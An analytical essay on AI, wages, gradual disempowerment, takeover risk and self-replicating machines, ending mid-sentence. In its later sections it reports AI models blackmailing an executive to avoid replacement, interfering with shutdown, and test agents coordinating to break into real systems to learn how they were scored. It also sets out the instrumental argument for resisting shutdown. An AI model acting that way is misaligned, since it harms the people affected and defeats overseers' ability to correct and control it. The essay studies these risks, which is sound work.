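In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson tried to explain how machines could raise wages for a long time and then make them collapse. Labour in his model is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them. Output also depends on ordinary computers and on other capital, such as factories. While computers are expensive, nobody builds the intelligent machines, and wages rise in step with output per person. Once the intelligent machines are worth building, investors put money into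 them until they are as profitable as ordinary computers. From then on, the wages of people and machines fall along with the price of computers.

In Hanson's example, that price halves every two years, so a wage of $160 a day would fall to $5 in a decade. Meanwhile, the world economy would double every 18 months instead of every 16 years. The timing is not very reliable, because Hanson assumes that new machines appear as soon as someone pays for them, but the order of events is plausible.

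Hanson also describes two ways people could prosper. Their incomes could grow rapidly if they kept a fixed share of the world's capital. Wages could also keep rising if customers insisted on being served by humans, perhaps for status, and kept spending a fixed share of the world's income on such services. In *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan says he and Hanson came to agree almost completely that human wages would fall to subsistence but human consumption would stay well above it. The poor in that future would be the machines, which would vastly outnumber people.

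Barnett's model for Epoch AI brings in land explicitly:

Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour (human and machine together), K is capital and W is land. The exponents a, b and c add up to 1. In a competitive market the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is aY/L. If a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, doubling labour and capital while land stays the same raises output by 87 per cent and lowers the wage by about 7 per cent, which a modest improvement in technology would offset.

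Rent is a bigger problem. The rent on a unit of land is cY/W, so it rises by 87 per cent, and a day's wage now rents only half as much land as before. Better technology doesn't help, because A raises wages and rents in the same proportion. If machines multiplied the workforce a thousandfold, a day's work would rent a thousandth of the land it rents now. People could still eat if food needed much less land, and farmers have already raised yields enormously. But this fall in the amount of land a wage can rent is the strongest support for Moravec's claim that competition for space could price people out, and it requires only that land stay scarce while workers multiply.

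In an economy without such machines, wages that fall below subsistence recover because workers die and labour becomes scarce. Barnett observes that machines would remove this limit on how far wages can fall, because they could keep working for the cost of their own energy.

He guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These odds are his judgement rather than an output of the model. The nearer date depends on AGIs multiplying much faster than the factories and railways they would work with. For the long run, he argues that technology cannot improve for ever, because even 1 per cent growth a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This argument is convincing about the very distant future, but it offers little evidence about the coming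 century.

In Restrepo's more optimistic model, workers as a group earn at least as much after AGI as they did before. The model assumes that computing power can eventually do every kind of work, including physical work through machines, and that its supply grows without limit. A person's wage then settles at or below the value of the computing power needed to do the same job. Output keeps growing while wages stand still, so labour's share of income approaches zero.

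To see why, imagine that a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before. They would produce as much as people used to. If they had been adding less than that to the wider economy, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy has already made every change that would raise output, so they must have been earning at least their old wages.

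This proof holds only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. A zone without AI also needs land, and would have to compete with the AI economy for it. Restrepo acknowledges this, but replies in a footnote that wages and the returns to land, taken together, would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor." That is true of humanity as a whole, but it does not help somebody who owns no land. Even without a shortage of land, some workers could lose badly. Restrepo finds that a group's wages would drop at once if machines suddenly learned to do the last task the group could sell.

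His figures also suggest that machines are far from matching humanity's total computing power. He puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and, based on a 2023 estimate, all the world's computers at about 10²¹. Even at the lower figure, 8 billion people had about 80,000 times the computing power of those computers. Closing that gap would take about sixteen doublings of the computers' total power. But machines may need far fewer, because a program can often do a job without imitating a brain.

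Restrepo and Barnett disagree mostly about whether something that people need will stay scarce. Trammell and Korinek note in *Economic growth under transformative AI* that land or energy might eventually halt growth, even though neither has recently been an important constraint. Past experience of cheap food is therefore only a rough guide to whether people could afford food in a robot economy.

Other economists have focused on who gets the gains. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz studied worker-replacing progress, technology that does people's jobs for them. Since total output rises, the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. Korinek and Stiglitz found that, under plausible conditions, governments could raise the money without discouraging production, even if machines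 came to dominate labour. But nothing in the market makes the winners pay this compensation.

In *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018) modelled an economy in which only capitalists and skilled workers save. They found that automation increased both growth and inequality across a wide range of variants of the model. The assumption about saving matters a great deal, because people who never save will not own robots.

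### What happened to the horses?

Machines have already priced horses out of most of their jobs. The number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below two million by 1924, according to Gregory Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). The United States had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900 and about 3 million in 1960, as Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee report in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015).

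The number of working horses peaked long after the invention of the steam engine. Railways carried goods between towns, but horses still had to haul them to and from the stations, so for decades the new machines created work for horses. Then lorries and tractors took over the hauling and ploughing. Hanson cites horses as an example of a technology first complementing a worker and later replacing it. Horses still had a comparative advantage in some work, and Clark adds that there was always some wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that wage would not have paid for the horse's feed.

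The example of horses supports only half of Moravec's argument, though. Horses lost their place because their work became worth less than their upkeep. Their upkeep did not become more expensive, since engines ran on coal and oil and did not bid up the price of oats.

More importantly, the comparison misleads because horses owned no land or shares in tractor companies, so they had nothing else to live on when their work lost its value. They could not vote for public support, and their owners decided how many foals to breed. Most people have at least some of the protections that horses lacked, but a landless labourer in a country with no welfare system is in a position close to the horse's.

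### What do the labour-market data of 2026 show?

So far, the data show a problem for some young workers but no general collapse. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026) that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. This could be the beginning of what Barnett fears, or a disruption like those earlier technologies caused before workers moved to other jobs. Rising wages would not show that workers are safe, because in Hanson's model wages rise until shortly before they crash. Moravec's argument also concerns huge numbers of robots that can do physical work cheaply, and nobody has yet observed an economy with such robots. Stronger evidence that people are being priced out would be a long fall in the food and housing that a day's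 wage buys while total output rose rapidly.

### What would keep a robot tax in force?

Moravec's own remedy, in *The Age of Robots*, was for governments to collect corporate taxes from robot industries and pay the money out as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. He also mentions an early 1980s proposal by James Albus, who ran the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, to give every citizen stock in trusts that owned automated industries. Citizens would own this stock, so a government would have to take it away from them, whereas the pensions would depend on whichever government was in power.

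Supporting everyone looks affordable. Giving 8 billion people 5 dollars a day would cost about 15 trillion dollars a year, or roughly 15 per cent of world output if that is taken as 100 trillion dollars, slightly below its current level. If output grew tenfold and living costs stayed the same, the share would fall to 1.5 per cent. Pueyo objects that if output soared while food remained scarce, living costs might rise so much that a tiny share of the world's income would buy very little, and he cites the role of biofuels in recent famines. A pension fixed in dollars could therefore fail in the same way as the steady dividend in the table. A pension tied to land rents would rise with the cost of land, which is what threatens people, and landowners cannot move their land abroad to escape the tax.

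Moravec relied on voters to protect the payments. He saw no reason to give robots the vote, and he thought the main job of human voters would be guarding their retirement benefits. Lawmakers would also build corporate law into the software that governs each firm, so that the firm would have no desire to cheat. If a firm misbehaved anyway, the others would withhold their services or use force against it.

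Moravec's own essay shows how the tax could erode. Poor countries might attract robot industries by charging them less, and communities that taxed too heavily would drive firms away and lose the revenue. Moravec thought these communities would learn "modesty of expectation", which works as long as the tax they can charge without losing firms still covers subsistence. He also expected some firms to end up in space, far from human tax collectors.

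Pueyo thinks competition would work against paying people, including shareholders. Firms grow largely from retained earnings, the money left after paying wages, taxes and investors and replacing worn-out equipment. If two firms of equal size each earn 10 per cent a year on their capital, and one keeps everything while the other pays out 4 of those percentage points, the firm that keeps everything will be more than six times as large as the other after 50 years. Pueyo concludes that firms with no effective human owners would probably outcompete the rest, and that even the rich would lose their income. He likens people living off such firms to parasites, which usually survive high death rates by producing many offspring.

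But a firm that pays no dividends still belongs to its shareholders, who can sell their shares or vote to change its policy. The danger comes from firms that nobody owns, and a law could forbid them. Taxes would not favour one firm over another if every firm had to pay them. Pueyo's scenario deliberately leaves out most such political limits, so it shows what unrestrained competition might do rather than what is likely to happen. He doubts that governments could reimpose the limits once they had handed enough power to markets.

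A tax that no firm could escape would require governments to cooperate and people to remain in charge of them. Moravec expected robot firms to study human psychology in ever greater detail to win customers, and to steer people with subtle cues "like adults redirecting toddlers". Firms could use the same methods to influence how people vote on the tax.

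## Could people lose control without a fight, and would machines have reason to harm them?

A robot tax protects people only while they control the government that collects it. They could lose that control gradually, by handing one decision after another to machines, or lose it to machines whose goals conflict with theirs. Joy read about the gradual loss in the passage by Theodore Kaczynski that Ray Kurzweil had quoted, and was troubled to see some merit in it.

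### Kaczynski's argument about dependence

In the passage Joy reprints, Kaczynski assumes that machines can do everything better than people. He argues that people would then either let the machines make their own decisions or keep control of them.

Kaczynski writes that if machines make their own decisions, nobody can guess how they will behave, and humanity will be at their mercy. He expects that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better, without people intending to surrender power or machines seizing it. Eventually society would become too complicated for people to run, and they would depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off "would amount to suicide."

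If people keep control, a small elite runs the large systems and no longer needs anyone else's work. A ruthless elite might exterminate everyone else, and a more humane one might lower the birth rate until the rest of humanity died out. A soft-hearted elite might meet everyone's needs and treat anyone who was dissatisfied. Kaczynski thought people looked after in this way might be happy but would not be free, and compared them to domestic animals.

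Kaczynski's account of dependence is plausible because each step benefits whoever takes it. But people can depend on something and still control it. A city cannot switch off its electricity supply without people dying, yet governments still regulate power companies and can replace their managers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis from 2026, counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and cannot realistically regain it. Kaczynski considers only whether people could turn the machines off. He doesn't explain why they couldn't change the machines' instructions or replace one machine with another.

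### Why institutions might stop serving people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) try to supply that explanation. Alignment usually means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to institutions, and ask why economies and governments serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other is that these institutions cannot work without people. This second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has seen what happens when it disappears.

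People earn money by working and spend it, which gives firms a reason to make what people want. Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of US output, and for more than a century about 60 per cent of output has gone to pay for labour. If machines did the work, that income would stop reaching workers unless governments or owners passed it on. Competition would also push firms to let machines choose investments and suppliers, because a firm that waits for human approval reacts more slowly. People might become richer while losing their say in what the economy produces. In the worst case, they could not afford necessities, as Moravec feared.

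Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a population of ideas and habits that spread from person to person. Many harmful ideas spread, but an ideology that ruined its followers usually disappeared with them. AI systems that write, recommend and even read most of what circulates could keep such an ideology going without healthy human followers. The nearest thing to an example so far is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models, some of which easily produce the same personality. The harm was small, but the personality persisted partly because machines could reproduce it.

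Governments need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Those funded mostly by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them, and the same might be true of a government funded by taxes on AI firms. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, so even a dictator has to keep some people on his side. Automated forces would remove that check. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI systems to draft the laws and explain them.

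People might try to use one institution to repair another, for example by having the state tax robot firms and pay everyone a pension. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would shift the problem to the state, because citizens would depend on it for their income when it no longer depended on their work. This is a serious objection to Moravec's plan because it explains why voters might be unable to defend the pension. Kulveit and colleagues also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the whole process.

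Other researchers have described how the drift might begin. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a firm can profit from AI work that nobody has checked, while everyone else bears the risk of a rare disaster. The result could be a "Hollow Economy" with soaring activity and little human control. Making firms pay for the risks they create would make this less likely, as would using AI to train people when apprenticeships vanish. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studied how people use language models, suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. Such teams could win because they are efficient, even if their work reflected human values less well.

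### Would everyone lose control, or only most people?

The most detailed objection concerns who owns the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if AI systems earn no wages and own no property, all the income from their work goes to people. If they did earn wages, competition from new copies might drive wages down to the cost of running a machine, and governments could tax whatever was left. The owners could also decide what culture to pay for, which would limit how hostile to humans that culture became.

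This still leaves most people in trouble. The critique accepts that power could end up with a few owners, executives and officials, but argues that those few would keep it if technical alignment had succeeded. They could ask honest AI advisers where events were heading, and they would need to strike deals with only a few rivals. Its rough estimate is that every human losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. That number comes from rough notes, but the reasoning behind it is good, and it makes Kaczynski's scenario of elite control look more likely than his scenario of runaway machines.

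Whether people stay in charge depends largely on how much doing so slows their firms down. If keeping control delays a firm by a single month, its owners lose almost nothing. But if it slows the firm's growth every year, rivals without that handicap will eventually dwarf it, just as firms that keep all their earnings outgrow those that pay dividends. Checking every decision would probably slow growth every year, but keeping the right to spend the profits, set the aims and dismiss the machines might slow it very little. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) draws a similar distinction and argues that people could keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems.

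But passengers can tell when they have landed in the wrong city, whereas owners who rely on machines to report how the machines are doing may not notice that something has gone wrong. The risk therefore depends heavily on what "aligned" means. If it means that each system does what its developer approves of, a thousand such systems could still produce an outcome nobody chose. The drift should be much easier to stop if "aligned" means that the systems tell people about that outcome and help to avoid it.

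People might not accept a gradual loss of control. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would slow them down. People react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour that a bank will fail can start a run that makes it fail, and the expectation of mass unemployment could likewise produce strikes, new laws or new parties before the machines arrive. A smooth loss of control therefore seems unlikely, but Jedlička thinks the worst disruption might come from the social conflict itself.

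### Why a machine might seek resources and resist shutdown

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), argued that machines could come into conflict with people even if nobody gave them a hostile goal. A goal here means an outcome that a system reliably acts to bring about, whether or not it feels anything. Bostrom also argued that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so a highly intelligent machine would not necessarily be kind.

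1. The system chooses whichever action best advances its goal.
2. It can foresee that it will make no more progress if somebody switches it off.
3. Unless something else counts against it, preventing the shutdown therefore advances the goal.
4. Energy, money and computing power help with nearly every goal, so acquiring more of them advances the goal too.
5. People use those resources and can operate the switch, which puts them in the way.

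A robot whose only goal is to deliver a parcel would have reason to disable its off switch, even if it had no fear of death. If it has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding when left running, and a 20 per cent chance of being switched off first by its owner, its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. Disabling the switch raises that to 90 per cent.

The result changes if the designers change the robot's goal by also giving it 0.9 of a point whenever it accepts a shutdown, which is as much as it could expect from carrying on. Leaving the switch alone is now worth 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.9, so the robot gains nothing by disabling it. The credit is hard to get right, because if it is slightly too high, the robot does best by provoking its owner into switching it off.

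Whether a machine would keep seeking resources also depends on its goal. A robot with one parcel to deliver needs one van, and if it stops when it has done well enough, it has no use for a second. A system that tries to maximise profit, or to make its success ever more certain, has no such stopping point. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models people bargaining with an AI. In the model, the gains from trading with people fall to zero as the AI stops depending on them. People lose nothing when the bargaining fails if the AI can get what it wants without taking anything they have, but an AI with insatiable goals will also want their land and energy.

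The model has a biological parallel in *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do an essential job they had done. People would be safer if the AI had much to lose from conflict, or if laws still bound it after people lost their bargaining power. If human productivity rose as fast as the machines' capabilities, imperfect alignment might also be enough to protect them. The same mathematics applies when a small group of people controls the AI. Everyone else's fate then depends on how much that group cares about them, as with the elite Kaczynski described.

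Even if all five steps hold, they do not establish a takeover. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales observes that it is not enough to show that AI systems might gain vast power, because one must also show that people would lose theirs as a result.

Critics object more broadly that today's systems are not single-minded maximisers. A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then reward it for helpful answers and finished tasks, which gives it many habits but no explicit goal. It often stops to ask a question or refuses a request. This is a good reason to doubt that the first step describes present machines. But a system doesn't have to maximise anything to work around an obstacle to its task, and developers increasingly reward agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) for completing their tasks.

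### Bringsjord's answer to Joy

Selmer Bringsjord, an American philosopher and computer scientist, thought Joy's argument about robots failed altogether. He accepted that the future might be dark but denied that Joy's reasoning could show it. He thought people should fear what some humans may do with robots rather than the robots themselves.

Bringsjord attacked two premises that Joy's case needs. The first is that machines with human-level minds will arrive. Bringsjord doubted this, and he sketched an argument against the theory that the mind is a kind of computation. If the theory were true, he reasoned, the world's best scientists should have built a thinking machine after enough years of trying. They started in 1950, and more than fifty years later no machine could converse as well as a sharp toddler, so he concluded that the theory was false. Machines now converse fluently, which removes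 his evidence against the theory but doesn't prove it true. He had added, however, that his case against Joy did not depend on this argument.

Joy's argument also assumes that people cannot ensure that such machines behave well. Kaczynski relied on the same idea in the passage Bringsjord called fallacious, where he wrote that nobody can guess what the machines would do. In slides on ethical robots, Bringsjord summed up Joy's view as "We can't" and proposed to regulate robots with computational logic. Engineers would write an ethical code as formal rules, and a robot would act only if it could prove that the rules permitted the action. A hospital robot might have a rule against giving a drug without a doctor's order. If it found no order in the records, it could not complete the proof and would not give the drug. Bringsjord (2006) wanted people to know in advance, from reasons in ordinary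 language, that a robot would follow the code.

Such a proof is reliable only if its rules and facts are correct. If someone enters a false order, the robot can still prove that it may give the drug, and will give it. Modern AI systems pose a bigger difficulty, because they learn from examples and contain no list of rules to reason from. Engineers could add a separate checker, but it would have to translate every situation into symbols before it could prove anything. Bill Hibbard made a related objection at the time in *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*. He argued that an intelligent mind learns its own model of the world from experience, and that this model could override ethics written directly in logic. He also complained that Bringsjord raised Joy's concerns only to rebut them.

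Bringsjord's method would not stop gradual disempowerment either. People could lose all influence even if every decision to replace a clerk or follow a machine's advice passed the ethical check.

Bringsjord's conclusion about human misuse is stronger than his argument for it. In Kaczynski's scenario, a ruthless elite misuses machines, and the machines need no will of their own. Simon (2020), discussing Bringsjord's paper, goes further, arguing that robots cannot be moral agents because they only do what their programming leads them to do. Perhaps so, but a machine that isn't to blame can still cause harm that nobody intended.

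### What AI systems have done against instructions

Experiments in 2025 tested whether models would disobey instructions in order to finish a task or avoid being replaced. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put 16 models from several developers in charge of email at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96 per cent of runs, and several competitors' models did so nearly as often. Telling models not to do such things reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

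The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to achieve their goals, so we can infer little about ordinary use from these rates. In a further test, Claude resorted to blackmail much more often when it said the situation was real than when it said it was being tested, which suggests that the models weren't only playing along with an obvious story.

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), the non-profit Palisade Research gave models simple problems and warned them that a shutdown was coming. Some models interfered with the shutdown even though their instructions told them not to, in up to 97 per cent of runs in certain versions of the experiment. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions were ambiguous. When they stated clearly that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, the models they tested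 stopped resisting, much as the parcel robot did when its goal changed. This suggests that the models were trying to complete a task and had no separate desire to survive. A carelessly worded instruction could still lead a model to resist shutdown.

In the most serious case so far, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

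METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. METR's August 2026 report described about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in isolation but had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR judged that their main aim was to learn how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

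That motive fits the argument about resources quite well. Knowing how the scoring works would help with almost any test, and the agents sought that knowledge although nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. The attack is not evidence that they wanted power or feared being switched off. It is also weak evidence of how an agent that books flights would behave, because these agents were in a hacking exercise that tested their ability to break into computers. Investigators have to infer motives largely from what agents write, which may not reveal everything that drove them. A full account of motive would also have to explain why about 500 agents did not join in.

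The attack still counts against Bringsjord's conclusion. People built the agents and the faulty test, but nobody used the agents as a weapon. Hundreds of them coordinated on something OpenAI had not authorised, and OpenAI took a week to trace the attack to them. Anthropic's models also breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, which the company disclosed at the end of July (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). Both companies paused some of their work afterwards. People found out and regained control in all these cases, so the incidents are evidence of unintended harm and poor supervision, but much weaker evidence that machines would try to displace humanity.

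### How likely do experts think extinction is?

In September 2026 several prominent researchers warned publicly about the risks of AI. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent (L.A. Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10 per cent within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate. He also said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

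In interviews that Palisade Research published, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent, and Nanda put it at 10 per cent or more. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that the people who agreed to talk were mostly those with something to say.

In one version of a question put to AI researchers in 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that further progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it in a "similarly permanent and severe" state of powerlessness. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median of 1,321 answers was 5 per cent, while the mean was 16.2 per cent because a minority gave very large numbers. When the organisers of that public event, held at Harvard University, put a similar question to their audience,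 the mean was 50.5 per cent. The audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk, so the gap shows how much the result depends on who answers.

AI Impacts, a research group, asked researchers about the same outcome in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. SMARTmania gives a median of 10 per cent and a mean of 18 per cent, from 1,489 answers. A quarter of the researchers said 1 per cent or less and a quarter said 25 per cent or more. Hanania concludes from this spread, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, that the field cannot agree on anything. The median doubled from 5 to 10 per cent between the two surveys, but the mean hardly moved. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median that far.

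Only about a tenth of the researchers AI Impacts approached took part in its 2023 survey, and people who worry about extinction may be more willing to answer. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because he thought the questions assumed a doomer's point of view. He told Scientific American in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that some questions required people to suppose that machines would outperform humans at every task. If many sceptics refused for the same reason, the published median is too high.

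More recent surveys covered other questions. In late 2025, 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, which is far short of extinction. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. People could favour that policy while estimating the risk very differently.

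The AI Impacts figures are therefore the best recent guide to what researchers believe about extinction or permanent disempowerment, though the researchers answered before the incidents of 2026. The figures do not show how much of the risk comes from machines with conflicting goals and how much from gradual drift or human misuse. A low estimate is also no reason for governments to relax because, as one of Hanania's readers pointed out, some optimistic forecasters have surely allowed for the chance that governments will ban or restrict the technology.

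## How close are machines to sustaining and reproducing themselves?

If machines wiped out humanity today, they would soon stop working too, because nobody would be left to run the power stations or replace worn-out chips. Joy thought this dependence would end almost as soon as machines became intelligent, since he considered an intelligent robot only "a small step" from a robot species.

A population of robots that lived without human help would need general intelligence, bodies capable of skilled physical work, and a supply of energy. It would also have to repair itself, make all its own parts, including chips, and pass improvements on to later machines. As of late 2026, machines are close to having general intelligence but far from making all their own parts.

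Novelists noticed how hard it would be for machines to sustain and reproduce themselves long before engineers did. Taylor and Dorin recount E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, in which a vast machine keeps everyone alive and repairs itself with a "mending apparatus" until the apparatus breaks down. In Joseph Kelleam's 1939 story *Rust*, robots that have outlived humanity try and fail to build more of their kind before they corrode.

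### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann set out to show how a machine could copy itself. Many people thought this was impossible. Some argued that a machine could only make things simpler than itself, just as a car factory can make cars but cars can't make a car factory. Others pointed out that the machine would need a description of itself. The description would be part of the machine, so it would have to contain a description of the description, and so on forever.

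Von Neumann's machine has four parts:

- a constructor, which can build any machine from a description of it
- a copier, which duplicates descriptions
- a controller, which runs the constructor and the copier in the right order
- a description of the constructor, the copier and the controller.

The controller first gives the description to the constructor, which builds a new constructor, copier and controller. The controller then gives the same description to the copier, puts the copy into the new machine and switches the machine on. The description doesn't have to describe itself, because the copier duplicates it without following it, as a photocopier can copy a recipe without cooking it. Living cells also use DNA both ways, reading it as instructions and copying it. Von Neumann lectured on his scheme in 1948, five years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA.

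The scheme also allows heritable change. If somebody edits the description to specify a stronger gripper, the next machine will have that gripper and carry the edited description, so its own copies will have one too. If a gripper gets bent, the copies won't inherit the bend, because the description hasn't changed. According to Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, von Neumann largely did not address whether a line of such machines would keep getting better.

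Von Neumann's most concrete version of a self-reproducing machine floats in a "sea" of spare parts. It picks up a part, checks whether its instruction tape calls for it, and throws it back if not. He later worked out a rigorous version on a grid of squares, each of which could be in one of 29 states. This showed that self-copying machines are logically possible, so mathematics does not rule out a robot species.

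But most of the work has already gone into making the sea of parts. Freitas and Gilbreath describe a robot that reproduces by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. It does make a working copy of itself, in a sense, but somebody else has done nearly all the work. To judge any claim that a machine reproduces, one has to know what it started with.

### Why the last few per cent matter

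Engineers use the term "closure" for the share of parts, materials and energy that a self-replicating system can supply for itself. The system also needs closure of information, meaning it can direct the whole process without outside instructions. Studies from around 1980 on manufacturing in space estimated closure of materials at 90 to 96 per cent for some factories, although those factories were not designed to copy themselves. The rest would be "vitamin parts" sent from Earth, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which are light but hard to make.

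A system with 96 per cent closure cannot make even one complete copy of itself without help. The table shows how much it would need from outside, by mass.

| Closure | Outside parts needed for 1 million tonnes of new machines | New machines possible from 1,000 tonnes of outside parts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100,000 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes |
| 96% | 40,000 tonnes | 25,000 tonnes |
| 99% | 10,000 tonnes | 100,000 tonnes |
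| 99.9% | 1,000 tonnes | 1 million tonnes |

The last column matters most for Joy's argument, because he feared exponential growth. Suppose a robot population has 99 per cent closure and people send it 1,000 tonnes of parts a year. It can then build 100,000 tonnes of machines a year however many robots it already has, so it grows linearly rather than exponentially. If each machine lasts ten years, the population levels off at a million tonnes, a limit set by whoever supplies the parts. If people stop sending parts, the population dies out within about ten years, unless it can salvage parts from old machines.

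Measuring by mass also understates the importance of what is missing. If machines could make 99 per cent of a 70-kilogram humanoid robot by mass, the remaining 700 grams could easily include every chip in its body.

Closing the gap is hard because each new part may need new tools, which have their own parts. *Are self replicating machines feasible* calls near-complete closure the most critical issue for self-replication, since the factory must make all its components and all the tools that make them. Suppose a factory contains 1,000 kinds of part, and the tools for making each kind add an average of 0.5 new kinds. The first 1,000 kinds then require 500 more, which require another 250, and so on, for a total of 2,000. The total rises to 10,000 if each kind adds an average of 0.9 new ones, and to 100,000 if it adds 0.99. If each kind adds one or more, the total grows without limit.

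The chain of machines needed to make other machines must end somewhere, because the world's existing industry makes all its own machines. But that industry is enormous and relies on human workers. Freitas and Gilbreath acknowledged that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be, and this is still the biggest unknown in any forecast of a robot species.

### NASA's 100-tonne seed

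A NASA study in the summer of 1980 made the most detailed attempt at an answer, designing a factory that would land on the Moon and copy itself. It would start as a "seed" of 100 tonnes, very roughly what four Apollo missions could have delivered to the surface. Mining robots would dig up lunar soil, and other robots would melt some of it with focused sunlight to pave a floor 120 metres across. One part of the factory would extract chemical elements from the soil, another would turn them into components, and a third would assemble the components into machines. A roof of solar cells would supply about 1.7 megawatts.

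Freitas and Zachary (1981) estimated that a full description of the seed would take 272 billion bits (34 gigabytes). A cheap memory stick can now hold that much, but someone would still have to write the instructions.

The seed would spend a year setting itself up and then make 100 tonnes of machinery a year. If each factory built one copy of itself a year, there would be 512 factories after ten working years and 131,072 after eighteen, when they would together make about 13 million tonnes a year. The team also considered faster growth, in which all the factories work together on the next one, so 100 factories would finish the 101st in a hundredth of a year. Output would then reach about 3.7 billion tonnes after eighteen working years, which the team compared with the output of all human industry.

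That comparison made the study famous, but it depends on perfect cooperation between millions of factories, with no breakdowns or delays. Without the cooperation, output is about 280 times smaller. Each working year in the study's table also takes two calendar years, so the eighteen working years take thirty-six calendar years.

The study's figures on closure have held up better. The team calculated how much lunar soil a factory would have to process to obtain the elements for one kilogram of new machinery. Between 2 and 14 kilograms would supply more than 90 per cent of the material. To supply all of it, a factory that used only 18 elements would need 45 kilograms, while one that used 84, as American industry did, would need 2,984. A new 100-tonne seed would therefore require 4,500 tonnes of soil with the simple design and almost 300,000 with the complicated one. Freitas and Zachary concluded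 that importing the last 5 or 10 per cent from Earth might well be cheaper.

These calculations cover only the chemical elements. A factory could have all the silicon it needed and still be unable to make a chip. Freitas and Zachary called their numbers for the seed's components "only crude estimates" and presented the design mainly as a proof of principle.

The NASA report's chapter on *Feasibility* proposed developing the technology in four stages:

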